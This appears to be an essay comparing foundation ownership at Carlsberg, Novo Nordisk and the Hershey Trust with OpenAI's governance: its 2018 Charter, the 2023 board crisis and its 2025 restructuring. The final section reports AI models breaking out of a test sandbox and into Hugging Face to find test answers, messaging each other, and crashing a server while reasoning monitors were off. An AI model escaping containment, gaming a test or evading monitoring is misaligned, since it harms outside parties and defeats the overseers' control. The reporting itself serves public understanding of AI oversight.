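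In 2014, Børsting and colleagues examined all foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones that earlier studies had missed. On average, these had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than other companies, but higher productivity. Large foundation-owned companies earned more than other companies of similar size, while small ones earned less. Foundation ownership therefore looks worse than the alternatives if every company counts equally, but better if companies are weighted by size.

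Novo Nordisk may account for much of the second result. Its return on assets rose from 19 per cent in 2005 to 45 per cent in 2012, and it was large enough to affect any average weighted by company size.

Thomsen also reports that foundation-owned companies survive longer, spend more on research, pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. The survival finding is the most relevant to a charter meant to preserve the company, but it is partly true by definition, because a company that disappears in a takeover usually counts as not having survived, and some charters rule out a sale.

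### What these studies can support

None of this research can show that foundation ownership causes a company to do well. Foundations rarely buy or sell their companies, so researchers have few chances to compare the same company before and after a change of owner. Founders also choose which companies to give away, and a founder whose business is failing has little to give, so foundation-owned companies were probably stronger than average to begin with. Thomsen acknowledges the problem of causation but still concludes that governments should encourage this form of ownership. He wrote or co-wrote most of the studies, and independent replication would make them more convincing.

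It seems safe to conclude at least that a large company can succeed under foundation ownership. This matters for AI because it counters the objection that a company must fall behind without a profit-seeking owner in charge.

The studies are much less useful on safety because they measure a firm's profits, growth, risk, productivity and survival, and sometimes its treatment of employees, but not harm to outsiders. A company that polluted a river for decades and never paid for it would appear in these data as stable, profitable and long-lived.

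Rare disasters would be hard to detect even if researchers looked for them. The study by Thomsen and Rose covered 20 companies over four years, or 80 company-years. If each company had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 45 per cent probability that the sample contained none.

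## How the Hershey Trust tried to sell the company and was stopped

The charters of the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations require their boards to keep control of a company. The founding deed of the Milton Hershey School Trust, which controls the American chocolate maker Hershey, has no such requirement. The trust exists to fund a boarding school for poor children, and in 2002 its trustees decided that selling the company would serve the school best. The company's home town objected, Pennsylvania's attorney general took the trustees to court, and they abandoned the sale.

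### A school with a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, signed the deed of trust on 15 November 1909. It gave a new school about 486 acres and reserved the income from the property for the school's upkeep, according to Hershey Archives' *HersheyArchives@30, Part 11*. Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) recounts that the school was to admit "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" and teach them a trade, with preference for boys from the three nearest counties. Later amendments opened it to girls, children of all races and children whose parents could not care for them. In 1918, after Catherine's death, Hershey gave the trust almost everything he owned, including his shares in the chocolate company, then worth $60 million.

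The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, and its directors also manage the school. Hershey left the trust company's own shares to the trust in his will, so these directors, like the board of a Danish foundation, have no outside shareholders who could replace them.

In 2002 the trust owned 32 per cent of Hershey's shares but had 77 per cent of the votes, because the company has two classes of shares. The stake was worth $3.3 billion, or 57 per cent of the trust's assets. The deed gave the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and did not require them to keep the Hershey shares.

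### Why trustees might owe the children a sale

An investor with most of his money in one company takes a risk that he could avoid at little cost. Suppose ten companies in different industries have the same expected return and risk, and their returns are independent. An investor who divides his money equally among them can expect the same return as from any one of them, but with a tenth of the variance. The standard deviation, which measures the typical swing in his returns, falls by about two-thirds. Trustees who ignore this expose their beneficiaries to extra risk with no higher expected return.

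The Hershey trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's or independent school's. A sharp rise in the price of cocoa or sugar could hurt both the company and the school. The recent collapse of the energy company Enron had also reminded the trustees that large firms can fail.

American trust law generally treats a failure to diversify as close to a breach of duty. Pennsylvania was more lenient because it had exempted older trusts when it introduced an explicit duty to diversify in 1999. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the general duty of prudence, which applied to every trust, would usually have required diversification anyway.

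They also argue that the trust's dependence on Hershey had harmed the company. After the Second World War, demand for chocolate boomed, but Hershey's chief executive was so worried about the school's income that he rationed the company's products and built silos for a huge reserve of cocoa beans rather than expand the factories. Hershey later fell behind its rival Mars.

### Eight weeks in 2002

In December 2001 the attorney general's office reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. The trustees rejected smaller steps, such as selling some shares back to the company, and asked Hershey to seek bids for the whole business. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the plan on 25 July 2002. In a press release that day, the trust company said it had "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (quoted in Education Week, 2002).

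Hershey's chief executive told his employees that he disagreed with the plan. Residents feared that a buyer would close the local factories, and they started a campaign called "Derail the Sale". The school's alumni association, six former trustees and both candidates in that autumn's election for governor also opposed the plan. One of the candidates was the attorney general, Mike Fisher.

Fisher met several trustees on 6 August but could not change their minds. On 12 August he petitioned the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in Pennsylvania, to make any sale subject to its approval. He later asked for an injunction to stop the trustees from committing to a sale before the court ruled. At the hearing on 3 September, his main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants,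 probably starting with the main one in Hershey, which was almost a hundred years old. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day.

The bidding continued, with a deadline of 14 September. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury made a joint offer of $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share.

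On 17 September the trustees met in a hotel and argued for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Just before midnight they voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one. Writing for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, Colins (2002) said the court had to decide only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for a temporary order. The majority did not decide whether an attorney general may block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public, and the case ended with that question unresolved because the trustees had already withdrawn.

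In October Morgan dismissed the injunction as moot but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general written notice of any future plan to sell control, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. Fisher lost the election in November. A week later he announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. All four new trustees came from central Pennsylvania.

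### The price of the lost sale

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the failed sale had cost. Their method, an event study, compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that its usual relation to the market would predict. They estimated this relation from the 100 trading days before the plan became public:

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return

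Here λ is a constant, φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares usually moved with the market, and the market return is the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

On 25 July Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. The model predicted a fall of 0.2 per cent, so the abnormal return was 25.5 per cent, about 21 times the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns in the earlier period. The injunction produced an abnormal return of minus 4.7 per cent, though the shares recovered more than half of this the next day. When the trustees abandoned the sale, the abnormal return was minus 11.8 per cent.

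In an event study of one company, a coincidence can look like an effect. Cadbury and two other competitors also had unusually good returns on 25 July, so other news may have helped the whole industry. Allowing for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6 per cent. Klick and Sitkoff also calculated abnormal returns for 600 randomly chosen days, to see how often large movements happened without news of a sale. By this test, the reactions to the announcement and the withdrawal were still very unlikely to be due to chance, but the reaction to the injunction was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

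Klick and Sitkoff put the loss from blocking the sale at about $2.7 billion for all shareholders, including $850 million for the trust. They seem to have overestimated both figures, because they applied the 25.5 per cent rise to the company's value after the announcement ($10.7 billion) instead of its value before (about $8.5 billion). The corrected loss is about $2.2 billion, including $700 million for the trust.

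The trust may still have lost more than that. Wrigley's bid was $26.50 a share above the price before the news, which would have raised the value of the trust's stake by nearly $1.2 billion. Klick and Sitkoff doubt that the bid is a good measure of Hershey's value, because Wrigley's managers may have been willing to overpay in order to run a larger company. But the school would have benefited from an overpayment too.

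The study is good evidence that the trust gave up a large sum, but weaker evidence for Klick and Sitkoff's further claim that society was worse off, because a share price reflects gains to shareholders but not losses to employees. If investors expected a buyer to raise profits by closing a plant, part of the rise in the share price reflected money that workers would have lost.

### The case for the town

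Judge Morgan made a similar point in his opinion, which Colins attached to the appeal ruling. He wrote that a buyer that pays a premium for a company must usually cut costs to earn it back, which would likely mean fewer jobs. He reasoned that the general public is the beneficiary of any charitable trust, so the attorney general could ask whether a trustee's decision was "inimical to the public interest" even if the deed allowed it.

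Morgan also doubted that the school needed the money. In 1999 the trustees had told his court that the school had $750 million of accumulated income, more than it would ever need, and had asked to spend some of it on a research institute. The court refused because the founders had not intended this. Morgan noted that the trustees had not explained why they could not sell some shares and still keep control. Milton Hershey had built the town, including its bank, theatre and hospital, around his factory, and he kept the controlling stake in the trust until he died in 1945.

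Some of the losses residents feared were not financial. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that the town would lose its identity without the company.

The trustees replied that a charitable trust benefits the public when it achieves its purpose, which here was to educate poor children. Judge Pellegrini, who dissented on appeal, warned that Morgan's reasoning would let the attorney general take part in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* adds that Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once.

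Klick and Sitkoff object that keeping the company was an inefficient way to help the town. If the trust had sold its shares and given the town the $700 million gain, each of the 12,771 residents would have received about $55,000. The deed would not have allowed this, since it reserved the trust's income for the school, but the comparison shows how expensive the protection was. The protection was also unreliable. In 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico, although a buyer might have cut more.

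The surplus weakens the claim that the children urgently needed a sale, but they could still have gained from one. The school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963, and a richer trust could have paid for more places. Jobs and community were legitimate concerns for a state government, but they fit poorly with a deed that named only the school as beneficiary. Fisher was also hardly a neutral judge of those concerns. His office had encouraged diversification before the protests began, and his election advertisements said he had saved more than 6,000 jobs.

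### The new law and later bids

Pennsylvania changed its law on 6 November 2002 to require trustees of a charitable trust to consider a company's economic importance to the community where the beneficiaries are. Before giving up voting control of a listed company that the founder gave to the trust, trustees must also notify the attorney general and ensure that the company's employees in Pennsylvania are told.

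Under the original law, if the attorney general challenged a sale, the trustees had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was necessary. A 2004 amendment moved the burden of proof to the attorney general, according to Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021). The attorney general must show that the sale is probably unnecessary for the company's future viability. The court must also find that the sale would breach the trustees' investment duties or damage the trust's charitable purpose. The trustees must give 60 days' notice, and the attorney general has 30 days to go to court.

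Hershey held informal merger talks with Cadbury in 2007, but they ended when the trust publicly promised to keep control. Later that year the trust replaced most of the company's board because of poor results, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation would do in 2025. According to press reports cited in MBELR, a business-law journal, Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez in June 2016, and Mondelez gave up two months later. By then the trust was even less diversified than in 2002, with more than two-thirds of its investments in Hershey. A 2016 Fortune article about reform at the trust suggested that a more stable board might be more willing to reconsider the stake.

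Alumni of the trust's school had less success than the town. In 2002 the trust made an agreement with the attorney general about how it would run the school, and in 2003 they modified it. The alumni association sued to restore the original terms, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company*. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association had no standing, or legal right to bring the claim. Capital Research Center, a think tank, quotes the court as writing that the founders had not intended the alumni to be a "shadow board".

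### Whom the attorney general protected

The residents of Hershey did not control the trust and were not its named beneficiaries, but they were able to stop the sale because a public official could go to court for them. Denmark's legality supervision gives officials a narrower role. Attorneys general would later help supervise OpenAI as well.

But Fisher was protecting a local employer, and nobody in the case argued that Hershey's products were dangerous. The law that followed has the same focus. Its special procedure applies when a trust is about to lose control of a company, and the attorney general must then address the company's viability and the trustees' duties. The procedure would not apply if the trust kept control while the company sold something harmful.

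The residents also had political advantages that people at risk from a product may lack. They lived in one place, knew what they might lose and could vote for or against the official deciding whether to help them. People exposed to a small chance of a disaster may live all over the world and not know they are at risk.

Morgan's idea of the public interest was broad enough to include safety, but it could also be used against safety. If the trustees had wanted to close a profitable factory because it endangered people elsewhere, the town could have made the same arguments about jobs and community to keep it open.

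## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the board crisis of November 2023

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations, published a Charter that named all of humanity as its beneficiary, whereas Milton Hershey's deed had named one school. Unlike the Danish foundations' charters, which are founding documents, OpenAI's Charter is a page of principles for pursuing the legal purpose stated in its articles of incorporation.

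In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back four days later. The evidence points to a breakdown of trust as the cause, although some observers speculated that the directors had tried to stop a dangerous technology.

### What OpenAI promised

In the Charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same outcome. That provision makes the company dispensable, so a founder who wanted to preserve a company would have no use for it.

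OpenAI also wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity cannot go to court to enforce that duty, so its legal force came from OpenAI's status as a charity. OpenAI's directors owed a duty to its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce it, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofits and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring.

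The stop-and-assist clause responds to OpenAI's fear that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Under that trigger, OpenAI would have to give up its own attempt even if the rival still had almost an even chance of not succeeding within two years.

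The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This can be reconciled with its commitment to stop competing if OpenAI leads until a safer developer overtakes it. But the need to stay at the cutting edge gives the company a reason to raise money and compete every day, while the commitment to stop applies only if it falls behind.

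At the 2026 trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, a witness named Campbell testified that so much computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### How the old structure backed the Charter

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors but decided in 2019 that it would need billions. It created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. *Not for Private Gain* quotes OpenAI's description of the safeguards at the time.

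OpenAI's main financial safeguard was a cap on what investors and employees could earn, with anything above it belonging to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would matter if AGI produced enormous profits, as OpenAI expected. Below it, investors had the same reason to want more profit as any other company's shareholders.

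Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The minority shareholders of Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have little say in how their companies operate, but they have not agreed to lose their money for the sake of outsiders.

Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, the largest backer, had no conventional shares and could claim only a limited part of one subsidiary's profits, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

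### Who would decide that a rival was close

The Charter does not name anyone to apply the stop-and-assist clause, so the decision would presumably have fallen to OpenAI's board. The directors would have had to judge that a rival shared the right values, took safety seriously and was ahead. The Charter contains no test for the first two conditions. For the third, the directors would have had to estimate the rival's progress from outside, since AI companies keep much of their best work secret. They would also have depended on advice from employees who had spent years trying to win and had a financial stake in winning.

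OpenAI wrote the clause for close races, but it is least likely to stop anyone in those and might never apply. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and a rival 55 per cent. The rival meets the example trigger, but OpenAI expects to get there first and can carry on. If the rival had made the same promise and was equally confident in its own work, it would carry on too.

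Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". In a *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment for the company to stop competing. However, the charter's clause also requires another project to be ahead, which Altman did not concede.

Probably no one could have forced OpenAI to keep its promise to step aside. It had no contract with any rival requiring it to do so. Its investors had accepted that the Charter came first, which weakened any objection they might make to a halt but gave the public no right to demand one. An attorney general could have argued that ignoring the clause betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI could have replied that humanity would benefit more if it kept competing, and the purpose is broad enough to support either argument.

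A deal with Microsoft in 2019 may have weakened the clause further. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had pushed for the clause, and preserving it was his top safety demand in the negotiations, according to Tech Brew. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in the *New Yorker* article. According to this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

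Eighty per cent seems too high. OpenAI could still have stopped its own work or shared its research, although the veto would have ruled out a merger, the most complete form of assistance. Amodei also now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to stop competing may be illegal. In 2026 four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company that stops on its own faces less legal risk, but OpenAI's Charter provides for agreements with the rival.

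### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

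*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever secretly sent the three independent directors memos about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. He had assembled about 70 pages of internal messages. In testimony reported by Fortune (2026), he confirmed that in one memo he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

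On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman would leave. OpenAI (2023) stated that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They reaffirmed their duty to the mission and the Charter, but the announcement contained no order to stop training a model or withdraw a product.

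The board then approached Anthropic about a merger while trying to recruit Amodei as OpenAI's chief executive, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Amodei quickly declined the job. According to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about merging. The talks failed because of what he called "practical obstacles", according to the Marketing AI Institute. He said that Toner, a director, had suggested the merger, but she disputed this.

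The board was looking for a new leader in an emergency when it considered joining Anthropic, a safety-minded rival. There is no sign that it had judged Anthropic to be closer to AGI, so this does not appear to have been a use of the stop-and-assist clause.

Meanwhile, Altman was at his house in San Francisco, organising his return. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly backed him (Fortune, 2024) and announced that it had hired him and Brockman to lead a new AI department. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse. By Monday 20 November Sutskever had changed sides. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's removal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He later testified that he had signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted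 to save the company.

On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders, who "were ready to welcome all of us" if the return had failed (Altman and Taylor). California Insider reported that, at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive.

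The Novo Nordisk Foundation could ignore investors' objections in 2025 because it had most of the votes. OpenAI's investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, yet the board gave way. This is probably partly because a drug company keeps its patents and factories when employees leave. Much of OpenAI's value was in its researchers, who could leave together for an employer that already had the money and computers they needed.

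### Why the directors acted

Toner has given much the same explanation since 2023. After leaving the board, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). In a 2024 podcast, she denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors and said that Altman had withheld information for years (Fortune, 2024). In testimony for the 2026 trial, she again cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the misunderstandings.

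The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It concluded that the old board had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

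This review warrants caution because OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the directors who oversaw it, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the review's integrity might make another investigation necessary. But Toner agrees with WilmerHale on the main point, and she had no obvious reason to protect the people who replaced her.

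Safety still mattered indirectly. The *New Yorker* investigation reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and that Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create the right environment for building safe AGI. Directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them may not know when a halt is necessary. The dispute therefore concerned the board's ability to protect the public in future, but there is no good evidence that the board was trying to halt anything in November 2023.

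### "Consistent with the mission"

During the crisis, a lawyer for OpenAI told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, and that it would be illegal for them not to resign at once. Toner considered this an intimidation tactic and replied that the company's collapse could "actually be consistent with the mission", according to *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*, a press report on her interview with *The Wall Street Journal*.

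Her critics took the remark as proof that the board was willing to wreck the company. Toner said in the same interview that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as quoted in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She has also said the directors did not want the company to fall apart. The writer of an online thread accused her of lying because this seemed to contradict her earlier remark. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, answers that the writer confuses what the board preferred with what it was prepared to do in the worst case.

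Marcus is right that the two statements are compatible. Toner also described the board's mandate more accurately than the lawyer did. The nonprofit's directors served its charitable purpose, and the investors had agreed in writing that they might lose their entire investment. The directors of the Carlsberg Foundation could not give Toner's reply, because their charter obliges them to protect the brewery.

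A collapse in November 2023 probably would not have served the mission. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same research without a nonprofit board in control. That was a reason to compromise based on the mission itself, and a better one than the lawyer's warning.

### New principles and an old Charter

American charities describe their mission in their annual tax returns. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. The first committed OpenAI to benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to sharing its plans openly. OpenAI dropped the promise of openness in 2018. In 2022 it added "safely", making its aim to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". The 2024 description is a single sentence defining the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

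Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, fears that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). OpenAI says it changed only the wording of its goal. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so the loss of "safely" is less of a break than it looks. The loss of the phrase about financial return may matter more, since it was the plainest statement that the mission did not depend on making money.

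*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the stop-and-assist clause and the fiduciary duty to humanity. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the document does not mention stepping aside for another project. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain this omission.

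The nearest replacement is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old clause in that it does not require a rival to be ahead, but it is an expectation rather than a commitment. It gives no example of a trigger, and OpenAI would continue competing once the problems were solved.

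AGI was also losing its role in OpenAI's contracts. Under earlier agreements, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison explains. The companies revised their deal on 27 April, the day after Altman published the principles, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, Brockman welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches. If OpenAI's leaders believe their model began the AGI era, they are unlikely to conclude that a rival will reach AGI first.

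They still worry about a race. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Common limits would also restrain competitors, unlike the 2018 clause, which required only OpenAI to stop competing.

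The full Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company has had a duty to publish it since 2025. OpenAI still presents the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, although its newer principles leave out the promise to stop.

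## OpenAI since its 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and turn the nonprofit into a separate charity working on health, education and science. OpenAI dropped this plan five months later. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring still benefited investors substantially, because it abolished the cap on their profits and ended the nonprofit's right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

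The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. These give the foundation considerable power over safety, including the power to halt a model's release. The foundation's safety committee has formally asked for two delays. But OpenAI's worst known safety failure of the following year happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

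### Control through a special class of shares

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms in six pages. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half. He said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI prioritized safety. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set out its own terms in a Statement of No Objection. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents point by point, and the main difference is that only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state.

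The foundation controls the company through special Class N shares. While it holds them, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors. Like the A shares at Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, Class N shares separate control from financial ownership, so the foundation could keep control with a much smaller financial stake.

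The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell its controlling shares, but the OpenAI Foundation may give up its Class N shares if its board chooses. The foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control. He may hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the deal, but the memorandum doesn't expressly give him a veto. He would probably have to go to court to stop the deal, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did with Hershey. Pennsylvania law now gives its attorney general 60 days' notice.

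Investors also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although investors can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation had 26 per cent of the ordinary shares in October 2025. If every share has one vote and the foundation opposes a dismissal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares must vote for it. The foundation would then appoint the replacement. Investors could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but they would find it very hard to take over the board.

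Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the California memorandum, and they must take any dispute to a court in San Francisco. Neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. The public therefore depends on future attorneys general to keep the agreement in force and to sue if OpenAI breaks it.

### A duty to consider only the mission

On most matters, the company's directors must balance investors' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security, its certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who voted to release a dangerous model because investors needed the revenue would break this rule. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have no such rule for their directors.

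OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that could help hackers presumably counts as one. But OpenAI might treat a military contract or lobbying against a safety law as ordinary business, in which case the directors could consider profit. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

The mission is also broad enough to justify a risky release. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity while competing with one another. A director could argue that the mission requires OpenAI to release a risky model, either to pay for research on safer ones or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A director who cared only about profit would make the same decision. The rule forbids a motive,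 and a director's motive would be hard to prove in court.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the foundation's board. A contract requires the company to give it an "effective approval right" over actions that concern safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

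The public can't check how far these powers extend because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority. The memorandum describes the committee's measures as going "up to and including halting the release of models" and does not mention stopping their training or their use inside the company. But the committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so its approval right may extend to training.

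Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the best evidence of what the committee does. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had delayed a model many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. It is hard to conclude more, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The committee had its powers for a year before the restructuring, so one or both delays may date from then. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them.

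At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation differently, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. But the settlement makes the foundation responsible for supervising the company's safety work, and Not For Private Gain reasonably found it worrying that he didn't mention this.

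Musk's suit had not changed OpenAI's structure by September 2026. The foundation still held its Class N shares, and the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of that ability.

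*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The company normally monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run these monitors during the tests.

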